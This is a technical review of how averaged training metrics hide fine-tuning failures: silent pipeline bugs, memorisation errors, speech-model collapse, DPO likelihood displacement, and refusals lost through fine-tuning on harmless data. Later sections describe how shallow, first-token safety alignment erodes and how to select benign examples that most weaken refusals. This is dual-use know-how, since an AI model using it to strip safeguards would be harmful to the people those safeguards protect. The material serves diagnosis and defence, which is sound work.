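Token exposure reveals this fault immediately if it includes a count of the end tokens that contribute to the loss. That count should equal the number of replies, and here it is zero. The share of reply tokens in the loss is a poor guide because it falls only from 100% to 99.5%. Plumbline has a stricter test, which runs every training example through the data pipeline and compares the tokens and the mask with a version built from the model's official chat template, the format that marks turns in a conversation. The test needs no training or GPU. Wen and colleagues report the fault but don't measure how much longer the model's replies became. The released model could presumably end its replies already, so the damage would depend on how much fine-tuning changed the model.

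The fault comes from a survey of five recent models in three training frameworks, in which Wen and colleagues found 61 problems. They call 32 of these silent because the run continued without an error and the loss kept falling. Their table shows which kind of check found each problem first:

| Kind of check | What it examines | Silent problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Data, loading, saving, optimiser steps and export, each against a trusted reference | 23 | 26 |
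| Architecture | Loss and gradients of one training step, against the model's own reference code | 6 | 10 |
| Code reading | The framework's source code | 2 | 4 |
| Convergence | Whole runs, for stable training to the end | 1 | 21 |

Eleven of the silent problems concerned tokens or loss masks, and the lifecycle checks found all of them. Monitoring whole runs found many crashes and stalls but only one silent problem. Which check finds a problem first depends partly on which one finishes first, so a better comparison is that at least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed the convergence checks.

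Those checks test whether training is stable but not whether the loss has the right value, which would sometimes have been enough to catch an error. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, it transposed a weight matrix in each of the model's 32 expert modules. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed the checks. Anyone who knew the correct starting value would have noticed. In another case, the loss looked normal throughout, even though low numerical precision had prevented a step from changing 92% of the sampled weights it should have changed.

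The survey doesn't give a failure rate for fine-tuning in general. The models were new, the frameworks' support for them was immature, and the checks tested for software faults rather than changes in behaviour. A check against a trusted reference also can't detect a mistake in the reference.

### One position that derails the rest

A token that counts fully towards the loss can still make the output wrong. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to memorise texts of 50 to 10,000 tokens and recite them word for word. The training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, whose rank sets the number of new parameters. In the hardest version, the tokens were random, so the models couldn't use grammar or meaning to predict the next one.

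The models recited by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. A token with a probability above 0.5 is therefore always chosen. A token below 0.5 is chosen only if no other token is more probable, as when it has 0.4 and the next most probable token has 0.3.

On random text, Qwen3-8B had a few positions where the correct token's probability stayed below 0.5 even as the rank increased. Xu and colleagues call these positions stubborn. In 28% of failed recitations, the first wrong token was at position 153. Across 155 cases, the positions of the first stubborn token and the first wrong token had a rank correlation of 0.908.

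Part of that correlation is guaranteed. If every token before the first stubborn position has a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding copies all of them correctly, so the first error can't come before that position. In the experiment, the first error also usually came soon after it. The number 153 probably has no wider meaning, because the test uses a single sampled document.

An invented example shows how little one such position affects the mean. A text has 1,000 tokens, and the model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.999. At position 153, the correct token has a probability of 0.3 and a rival has 0.6. The loss is then

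$$\frac{999\times 0.0010+1.204}{1000}=0.0022\ \text{nats per token.}$$

Without the hard position, the average loss would be 0.0010, and either value looks like almost perfect learning. But in free generation, the model copies 152 tokens and then writes the rival token. Because the text is random, the model is unlikely to find its place again. If everything after that is wrong, its accuracy is 15.2%. It would be 0.4% if the hard position had been the fifth.

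Xu and colleagues found runs with both mean loss and token accuracy near zero. This is impossible under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. If the model's greedy choice is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss at that position is at least 0.693 nats. At a mean loss of 0.01, no more than 1.4% of positions can be wrong. The reported accuracies must therefore come from free generation, although the paper's formula uses the correct earlier tokens. A developer who measured accuracy by that formula would have seen nearly 100% in the same runs.

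The authors also changed the training. In the simplest version of their method, MemFT, a token counts towards the loss only while its probability is below 0.5, so the model spends its updates on the positions that can still fail. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on random text, averaged over all the lengths:

| LoRA rank | Ordinary fine-tuning | MemFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 33.1% | 47.5% |
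| 64 | 40.2% | 91.1% |
| 128 | 40.0% | 100.0% |

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the only change was which tokens received gradient. It also weakens Xu and colleagues' claim that the stubborn positions are intrinsically hard and resistant to added capacity. At rank 128, the same model learned every position once the easy tokens no longer received gradient.

In an ordinary answer, unlike a recitation of random tokens, many tokens have a probability below 0.5 because several words would do equally well, so counting them would constantly raise false alarms. The count is useful where one particular token has to be right, as in a password, a dosage or the choice between a tool call and an answer. The 0.5 threshold applies only to greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, a model that gave each of the 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.999 would still recite the text perfectly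 only 37% of the time.

### Collapse and recovery in speech models

Speech recognition is a more practical test because researchers can count errors against a correct transcript of each recording. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three speech models on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects. They tracked the evaluation loss and the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. The models produced their transcripts by free generation.

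With a learning rate of 0.0001, recognition collapsed within the first few of 391 updates in all three models. Over the first ten updates, errors peaked at update 3 in Qwen3-ASR, at update 5 in FireRed-LLM and at update 6 in MiMo-Audio. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM then recovered quickly and ended with about as few dialect errors as they did with a learning rate ten times lower, but MiMo-Audio never recovered properly. The evaluation loss changed much less than the error rate and gave little sign of how severe the collapse was or when it occurred.

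The level of the loss was still informative about the outcome. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three models failed for good, and their final loss was more than twice that of the successful runs. But their loss also fell for most of the run, so the downward trend was misleading.

Teacher forcing probably explains much of the gap, because in free generation one wrong character can lead the model to drop a phrase or start repeating itself. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it does report experiments that swapped layers between the original and partly trained models. The two sets of layers worked badly together during the collapse and better during the recovery. The layers responsible differed between models.

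They also tested a gradient measure. At each update they computed one gradient per dialect, stacked the five in a matrix and took its singular values. If $q_k$ is the share of the squared singular values that belongs to the $k$-th one, the effective number of directions is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}q_k^2}$$

A value of 1 means that all five dialects push the weights along the same line, and 5 means that they push equally hard at right angles to each other. In successful runs $D_{\text{eff}}$ rose to nearly 5 and stayed there, while in failed runs it stayed low or kept fluctuating. Wang and colleagues prefer it to the cosine similarity between gradients, partly because gradients with so many entries are often nearly at right angles by chance. The same objection applies to $D_{\text{eff}}$, which equals 5 if and only if the gradients are at right angles and equally large. It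 separated good runs from bad ones in nine cases, but recognition could recover before $D_{\text{eff}}$ settled, so it would have been a poor warning sign of the collapse.

The successful models also became worse at Mandarin, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. This lasting loss could occur without the collapse. In one experiment, scaled-down updates from an earlier run replaced the early updates, and training then gradually returned to normal. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM no longer collapsed, but their Mandarin still deteriorated later. A developer who checked only for early damage would have missed this later decline.

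### A near-synonym that stays ahead

A correct word can gain probability throughout training and still not be the word the model writes. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studied this with ten hand-picked sentences whose correct ending has a close rival. One is "The surgeon whose patient died on the table was consumed by", where the correct word is *remorse* and the rival is *guilt*. The main experiments used five small models with 70 to 410 million parameters.

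Invented numbers show how the loss can improve without changing the output:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word | 2% | 30% |
| Near-synonym | 10% | 45% |
| All other words | 88% | 25% |
| Loss at this position (nats) | 3.91 | 1.20 |

The loss falls by more than two thirds because it depends only on the probability of the correct word. The near-synonym also becomes more probable, and greedy decoding still outputs it.

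Near-synonyms rise together because of how the last layer works. The model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, the hidden state, and each word $w$ has a vector $u_w$ of its own. The word's logit is the dot product $u_w\cdot h$. Training on the correct word $g$ moves $h$ towards $u_g$ and away from the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the rival $c$ has a similar vector, its logit rises too. With all word vectors scaled to length 1, the logit gap between the two words grows at the rate

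$$\frac{d(z_g-z_c)}{dt}=\eta\,(1-G)\,\bigl[1-(p_g-p_c)\bigr]-\eta R$$

where $G=u_g\cdot u_c$ is the overlap between the words and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $R$ is the effect of all other words, and it is positive when the probable ones resemble the correct word more than the rival. In one of the models, *longing* and *yearning* have an overlap of 0.85, while *purpose* and *meaning* have an overlap of only 0.30. The factor $1-G$ is then 0.15 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second. If $R$ is small and neither word leads by much, the gap between *longing* and *yearning* grows 4.7 times more slowly. (The paper gives 5.7, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

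This derivation, in the paper's appendix, uses only the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. It also implies that the rival's advantage is temporary unless the other words prevent the correct one from catching up. As long as $R$ is small, the correct word keeps gaining on its rival and will eventually overtake it with a longer run or a higher learning rate.

Most of the paper, however, uses a score based on density matrices, a tool from quantum mechanics. The authors say that nothing about the words is physically quantum and that they borrow the mathematics only to account for similarity. The score credits each word with some of the probability of every word that resembles it, then subtracts the rival's total from the correct word's:

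$$\Phi=(p_g-p_c)(1-G^2)+B$$

Here $B$ is the contribution of all the other words. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni treat a negative $\Phi$ as a sign that the rival is still winning. But the model chooses words by their probabilities, and the sign of $\Phi$ does not always match which word is more probable.

They disagree in the paper's most striking failure, where the correct word was *terror* and the rival was *fear*. While Pythia-70M trained, the probability of *terror* rose from 0.0002 to 0.078, but $\Phi$ ended at −0.116, lower than where it had started. The other words contributed −0.177, which leaves +0.061 for the first term. Dividing by $1-0.466^2$ gives *terror* a lead of 0.078 over *fear*, equal to the entire probability of *terror*. The probability of *fear* must therefore have been close to zero, so *terror* had overtaken it by a wide margin.

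Another test in the paper suggests the same for the other two sentences counted as failures. This test sets the probability of the rival near-synonym to zero in the final models and rescales the rest. If the rival had probability $q$, this multiplies the correct word's probability by $1/(1-q)$. The correct words had probabilities of about 6%, 9% and 12%, and removing the rival raised each by at most 1% of its value. Each rival therefore had a probability of about 1% or less, which is below the correct word's, though some other word may still have been the most likely.

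The density matrix is therefore not needed to explain why near-synonyms separate slowly, and the paper's three failures exist only if one accepts its score. The sudden jumps in the paper's title may also depend on that score. For *longing* in SmolLM-360M, $\Phi$ jumped by 0.69 in one step while the tracked logit gap grew by 0.009. If that were the model's real logit gap, the ratio between the two words' probabilities would have changed by less than 1%. However, the paper computes the gap from vectors scaled to length 1, and real logits also depend on the vectors' length, so the tracked gap may not be the one that determines the probabilities.

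A simpler diagnostic is to compare the probabilities of the correct word and its rival at each checkpoint, and to check whether either is the most probable word. Like $\Phi$, this requires someone to name the rival first. Choosing *guilt* over *remorse* is rarely a serious error, but such errors matter more when similar words have different consequences, such as the names of two drugs.

### Preference training that makes the preferred answer less likely

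In supervised fine-tuning, the loss can at least fall only if the correct tokens become more probable on average. Direct preference optimisation has no such guarantee. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

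where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, often around 0.1. Only the difference between the two log ratios matters. Suppose that the preferred reply starts with a log-probability of −40 and ends at −50, while the rejected reply goes from −42 to −72. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin $m$ rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127. The preferred reply has nevertheless become 22,000 times less likely. Developers also track how often the preferred reply has the higher margin, and this metric looks perfect too.

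The lost probability has to go to replies outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply increase the probability of "Yes".

The word vectors from the previous example explain how. At a single position, DPO moves the hidden state along $u_{\text{No}}-u_{\text{Never}}$. Suppose that the vectors have only one coordinate, which measures how negative a word is, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The difference is then −1, so the update makes the hidden state less negative. One step of size 1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1:

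| Invented numbers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 60% | 41% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 8% |
| "Yes" (in neither reply) | 10% | 51% |
| DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.644 |

The loss correctly records that "No" has gained on "Never". It doesn't record that the most likely answer now has the opposite meaning.

#### Predicting displacement from hidden states

For whole replies, the first-order estimate from the first section gives the condition for displacement. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. One small step of DPO changes the preferred reply's log-probability by

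$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\bigr]$$

The preferred reply becomes less likely when $g^+\cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, because pushing down the rejected reply then lowers the preferred reply's probability more than pushing up the preferred reply raises it.

Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a proxy. In the last layer, each token's gradient is the product of its logit error and the hidden state at its position. The dot product of two replies' gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of positions, and each term contains the dot product of two hidden states and a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Leaving out the coefficients gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

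$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Bigl\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\ \sum_j h_j^-\Bigr\rangle-\Bigl\|\sum_k h_k^+\Bigr\|^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the two replies. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one forward pass for each reply and no backward pass.

The shortcut discards information about decision tokens. Where two replies choose different tokens at the same position, the coefficient it omits is often negative, which means the position helps the preferred reply. For "No" and "Never" in the table above, the coefficient is −0.44. The score still counts the similar hidden states there as harmful. Its length-normalised version uses the mean hidden state of each reply, so one decision among 200 tokens has little influence on it. The score is therefore better at finding pairs of replies that are similar throughout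 than at finding the token where they differ.

#### Refusals lost through preference training

Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that displacement could undo safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using replies the model had written, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many pairs contrasted two refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made refusals in general less likely and harmful answers more likely. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores largely prevented this.

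That intervention makes the result more convincing than a correlation between score and damage alone would be. Llama-3-8B is an old model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. But the lesson about measurement still applies, because the loss and the margin are computed from the two replies in each pair, and the harmful answers appeared in neither. A developer could have detected the displacement by plotting the preferred reply's log-probability on its own, and the change in behaviour by counting refusals in free generation.

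Displacement can be harmless. If the probability moves to replies as good as the preferred one, users may notice nothing. A fall in the preferred reply's log-probability is therefore a reason to sample from the model and see which replies have become more likely.

#### What later work added

Ren and Sutherland (2025) identified another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token raises the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 24%, 5% and 1%, and the 5% token is the preferred one. A step of size 1 that targets only the 1% token, to make it less likely, changes these to 79.6%, 17.2%, 3.0% and 0.2%. The preferred token loses two fifths of its probability, although the step did not target it.

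Where DPO pushes the preferred token up and the rejected one down from the same prefix, the upward push would outweigh this loss. But once the two replies diverge, the model reads different prefixes, and the rejected reply's later positions receive only downward pushes. Because the same weights serve both replies, the effect can spread to the preferred one. To counter this, Ren and Sutherland first train on both replies with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the rejected reply more probable before DPO begins to push it down.

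The problem also occurs outside DPO, in training with GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers could gain very little probability, or even lose some. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including steps that correct answers share. When they reduced the penalty on the tokens that most lowered the probability of correct answers, results on mathematics problems improved. In *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (December 2025), Deng and colleagues described the same decline in models that learn to use a search tool. As replies became less probable, they produced larger gradients, which drove the decline further until training collapsed.

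## Harmless training data and the loss of refusals in the first tokens

Like preference training, fine-tuning on an ordinary task such as summarising conversations can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This can happen even when the data contain nothing harmful and the model gets better at the task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in chat models trained on harmless instruction data such as Alpaca. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the effect appeared with some models and datasets and was almost absent with others. Where it occurs, much of the change seems to be in the first few tokens of the reply.

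### Better task scores and fewer refusals

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small chat models from Meta and Google on three harmless datasets: SAMSum (summarising), SQL Create Context (writing database queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They then sent each model the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table counts replies with the worst score as harmful.

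| Model | Training data | Task score, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SAMSum | 25.5 → 51.7 | 1.5% → 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL Create Context | 14.9 → 99.1 | 1.5% → 15.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 25.5 → 41.7 | 1.5% → 3.3% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SAMSum | 36.0 → 51.5 | 1.8% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SQL Create Context | 88.0 → 99.2 | 1.8% → 2.8% |
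| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | GSM8K | 28.5 → 63.3 | 1.8% → 2.9% |

All six task scores improved. However, Llama-2 became at least ten times as likely to give a harmful answer after fine-tuning on two of the three datasets, while Gemma barely changed. Llama-2 trained at four times Gemma's learning rate, so this difference doesn't show that Gemma is more robust.

No breakdown of the training loss would have revealed the lost refusals directly. The data contain no harmful requests, so the token exposure of refusals is zero. The loss at every position depends only on how well the model summarises, writes queries or does sums. To find the change, a developer has to send the fine-tuned model harmful requests and check its replies.

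Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always cause a large rise in harmful answers. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic, and its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 90.9%. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 1.6% to 1.3% on one benchmark of harmful requests and from 3.0% to 2.5% on another, and rose from 7.0% to 8.0% on a third.

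In January 2026, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the choice of training objective explains such differences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Two of their six objectives were ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other four were:

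- Conditional fine-tuning places a control marker before each prompt, for instance one that stands for safe replies, and uses the marker again when the model is in use.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the supervised loss.
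- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

They tested the models with harmful requests reworded in five ways that make a refusal less likely, and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. They conclude that the training objective hardly matters up to 50,000 tokens. They report that, from about 200,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO lead to the largest number of harmful answers and ORPO to the smallest, and that the KL penalty also reduces the number.

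Their averages over all budgets support only part of this. On GSM8K, ORPO does have the lowest rate, at 6.8%, but supervised fine-tuning is second lowest at 8.5%, and the KL-regularised models have the highest rate, at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, all six objectives lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage points either way. An average over budgets could hide a gap that appears only at the largest budgets, so the conclusion about scale may still be right. But the evidence for the KL penalty is weak, and its coefficient of 0.001 may have been too small to have much effect.

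ORPO and DPO also received safety training that plain supervised fine-tuning didn't, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe replies as the rejected half of the preference pairs. ORPO's low rate of harmful answers may therefore come from the pairs rather than from the objective. At 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, ORPO was less accurate than inoculation prompting (60.0% against 73.5%), with a similar rate of harmful answers (8.7% against 9.3%).

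### Divergence at each position of the reply

To see why harmless data can affect refusals at all, Qi and colleagues first measured where in a reply safety training had changed the model. They compared each chat model with the base model from which its developers had made it:

1. They collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests from another model.
2. They gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer.
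3. They computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at position $k$.
4. They averaged the result over the answers, separately for each $k$, and plotted it against $k$.

In symbols, the height of the curve at position $k$ is

$$\bar D_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<k})\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th request and $y_{i,<k}$ the start of its answer. This is still an average, but it runs over answers and keeps the positions apart. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the curve is high at the first few tokens and much lower after that. The chat model thus differs from its base model mainly in how it would begin. Given the first words of a harmful answer, it continues much as the base model would.

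A second experiment shows that the first words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The Llama-2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The Llama-2 chat model starts 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of its safety could therefore come from starting with those words.

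The same experiment suggests why safety training stops at the first tokens. The base model can already continue a reply that begins with an apology and a refusal, so training has little left to correct after that. People also don't normally write training examples in which an assistant begins to help with a crime and then refuses, so the model gets almost no practice in refusing partway through a reply.

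Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar curve for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, falling from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They explain it differently, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients than late ones because they influence everything that follows. They also counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model. Over the course of the reply, that count fell from 45 to 35 for harmful requests and from 30 to 25 for harmless ones. Part of the decline is therefore unrelated to refusals, and training of any kind may change the start of a reply more than the rest.

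As with the tool calls in the first section, an average over the whole reply hides such a change. Suppose that the first token determines whether Llama-2 refuses, and that fine-tuning cuts the probability of a refusal from 98.5% to 76.6%, which matches the rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The divergence at that token is 0.45 nats, but averaged over 325 tokens, the length of one refusal that Qi and colleagues quote, it is only 0.0014 nats per token. A plot of divergence by token position would show the change, but only on harmful requests, because the original model does not refuse to summarise conversations.

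### How harmless examples reach the opening

For fine-tuning on harmless data, Qi and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient at each position instead of the divergence. On both SAMSum and SQL Create Context, the gradient in Llama-2 was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to the model's earlier training, which left it tending to open helpful replies with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The answers in these datasets begin with the content instead, so the model gives their first tokens a low probability, which produces large losses and gradients.

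They hypothesize that these updates carry over to other prompts. On this account, training the model to drop its set phrase and go straight to the answer also makes "I cannot" less likely, because the same weights determine how a refusal begins. The timing is consistent with this hypothesis, as harmful answers increased mostly within the first ten steps. In the runs they followed step by step, the rate on SAMSum rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On SQL Create Context, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end of the run.

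If the hypothesis is right, the training loss falls partly because of the change that does the damage. Suppose the model gives the first word of a 30-token summary a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word is 6.9 nats, which adds 0.23 to the mean over the summary. A few steps later, the word's probability is 0.5 and it adds only 0.02. The mean loss has dropped by 0.21 nats, which looks like quick progress on the task, although the model may have learned little more than to leave out its usual greeting.

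The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. A large gradient at the first token of a summary shows that the token strongly affects the weight update, but not how that update changes the model's response to a harmful request. The dot product described in the first section would test this by comparing the gradient of the loss on a summary's first token with the gradient of the log-probability of "I cannot" after a harmful request.

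### Shifts in the middle and at the end

In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (March 2026) also found the largest shifts at the start, but they found others further on. They compared the fine-tuned model with two references instead of one: the safe chat model before fine-tuning, and a copy they had deliberately made unsafe, which they call the safety-degraded model.

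At each token of the training data they computed the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from each reference and subtracted one from the other. Let $c$, $s$ and $h$ be the next-token distributions of the fine-tuned, safe and degraded models. With the fine-tuned model as the first argument of both divergences, the logarithms of $c$ cancel:

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,s)-\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,h)=\sum_v c(v)\log\frac{h(v)}{s(v)}$$

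The difference rises when the fine-tuned model gives more probability to tokens that the degraded model favours, so it shows the direction of a change, which a single divergence does not. If fine-tuning only replaces one polite phrase with another, and each reference model gives the two phrases the same probability, the difference stays the same.

Suppose the safe model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and the degraded one 10% of the time. Before fine-tuning, $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is −1.99 nats. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 70%, $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ rises to −0.71. The model is still closer to the safe reference, but it has moved a long way towards the degraded one. The ordinary divergence from the safe model would be 0.32 nats, but you couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had become more or less likely to refuse.

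Li and colleagues found the strongest shift towards the degraded model in the first few tokens, where agreements to help replaced refusals. They also found large shifts later in the reply, for instance at the seventh token. Some of the tokens involved refer to something harmful, such as "crime", while others seem harmless.

This doesn't contradict the curve that Qi and colleagues drew, because the two studies measured different things. Qi and colleagues measured where safety training had changed a base model, using harmful answers as the text. Li and colleagues measured where further training moves a chat model, using its own training data. About a fifth of that data, 22,000 of 112,000 examples, paired harmful requests with harmful answers, which could explain at least some of the later shifts. A word such as "crime" at a late position is therefore weak evidence about what happens when all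 the data are harmless.

### Tracing the loss to particular examples

Knowing where in a response the behaviour changed doesn't show which training examples caused the change. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for such examples by comparing harmless data with two small reference sets, one harmful and one safe. They picked out the examples most similar to the harmful set and least similar to the safe one, based on either the model's internal representations or the examples' gradients.

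The gradient version rests on the first-order estimate from the first section. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, and let $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the mean loss gradients on the two reference sets. A simple score of this kind is

$$a(z)=\nabla\ell(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-\nabla\ell(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Training on an example with a high score should make harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones, whatever the example is about. The scores depend on the reference sets, so different examples may score highly if a different collection of harmful answers is used.

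Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, did without reference sets. They treated the examples responsible as outliers and scored each by its influence on itself:

$$\text{Self-Inf}(z)=\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)=\|\nabla\ell(z)\|^2$$

This is how much a step on $z$ reduces the loss on $z$, up to a factor of the learning rate. It measures gradient size and contains no information about refusals. It works only if the harmless examples that a safety-trained model predicts worst are also the ones that weaken its refusals.

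To check this, Guan and colleagues selected 100 examples from each of two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat only on these. The table gives the mean harmfulness of its replies to HEx-PHI requests, scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, the mean was 1.18.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
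| 100 examples from matching against reference sets | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 examples from the outlier score, corrected for length | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Both methods find examples that can undo refusals, and the outlier score does about as well even though it uses no information about refusals. In a full dataset, the other examples seem to dilute their effect. The experiment doesn't establish that these 100 examples cause the small rise after training on the whole dataset, because a model trained only on them may behave very differently. Removing them and retraining on the rest would test this directly.

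The damage was also less hidden here than in the SAMSum runs. Fine-tuning lowered every model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, from 5.4 to between 2.9 and 4.1. A developer who ran that test would have noticed a problem, but not that it involved refusals.

#### The preference for short answers

Without the correction, more than 90% of the selected examples had exceptionally short answers, partly because the loss is averaged over an answer's $T$ tokens. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of size $g$ and the gradients of different tokens are at right angles. The squared length of the example's gradient is then $g^2/T$, so a two-token answer scores 100 times as high as a 200-token answer.

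Yet Guan and colleagues found that training on randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also severely weakened refusals. Such an answer contains only opening tokens, so its whole gradient falls on the positions that Qi and colleagues identified. The resulting models gave very short harmful answers and did worse on general tasks.

Training on short answers doesn't always make a model lose its refusals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to sort news, presumably on replies that were just topic names, and it kept its refusals. But they used a different model and trained it with LoRA rather than updating all its weights, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

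Guan and colleagues corrected the score by adding a reward for length:

$$\text{Self-Inf-N}(z)=\log\bigl(\text{Self-Inf}(z)+1\bigr)+\log(T+1)$$

The correction can overshoot, so a high score may mean only that an answer is long. Ranking by this sum is the same as ranking by the product $(\text{Self-Inf}+1)(T+1)$. If $g^2=100$ in the simplified case above, the product is 153 for an answer of 2 tokens, 126 for one of 20 and about 302 for one of 200. For long answers with small gradients, the added 1 makes up most of the first factor, and the score mostly measures length. How often this happens depends on the scale of the gradients, which varies between models. In practice, the corrected selection still improved on the original, producing more harmful and more detailed replies.

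### Remedies as tests of the diagnosis

If the first tokens are where refusals are lost, protecting those tokens should preserve refusals without harming the task. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the loss. At position $t$, let $\Delta_t$ be the log-probability that the original chat model gives to the training token, minus the log-probability from the model in training. The new loss multiplies the usual gradient at that position by

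$$w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start the two models are identical, $\Delta_t$ is zero and the weight is 1. As training makes the token more likely than it was, the weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its gradient has fallen to 48% of normal at the first position, 2% at the second to fifth, and 89% later on.

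They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warmup. The table shows the two changes separately for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, then the task score.

| Training | SAMSum | SQL Create Context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.4%, 51.7 | 15.4%, 99.1 | 3.3%, 41.7 |
| Standard with warmup | 3.8%, 51.9 | 3.3%, 99.1 | 2.9%, 41.6 |
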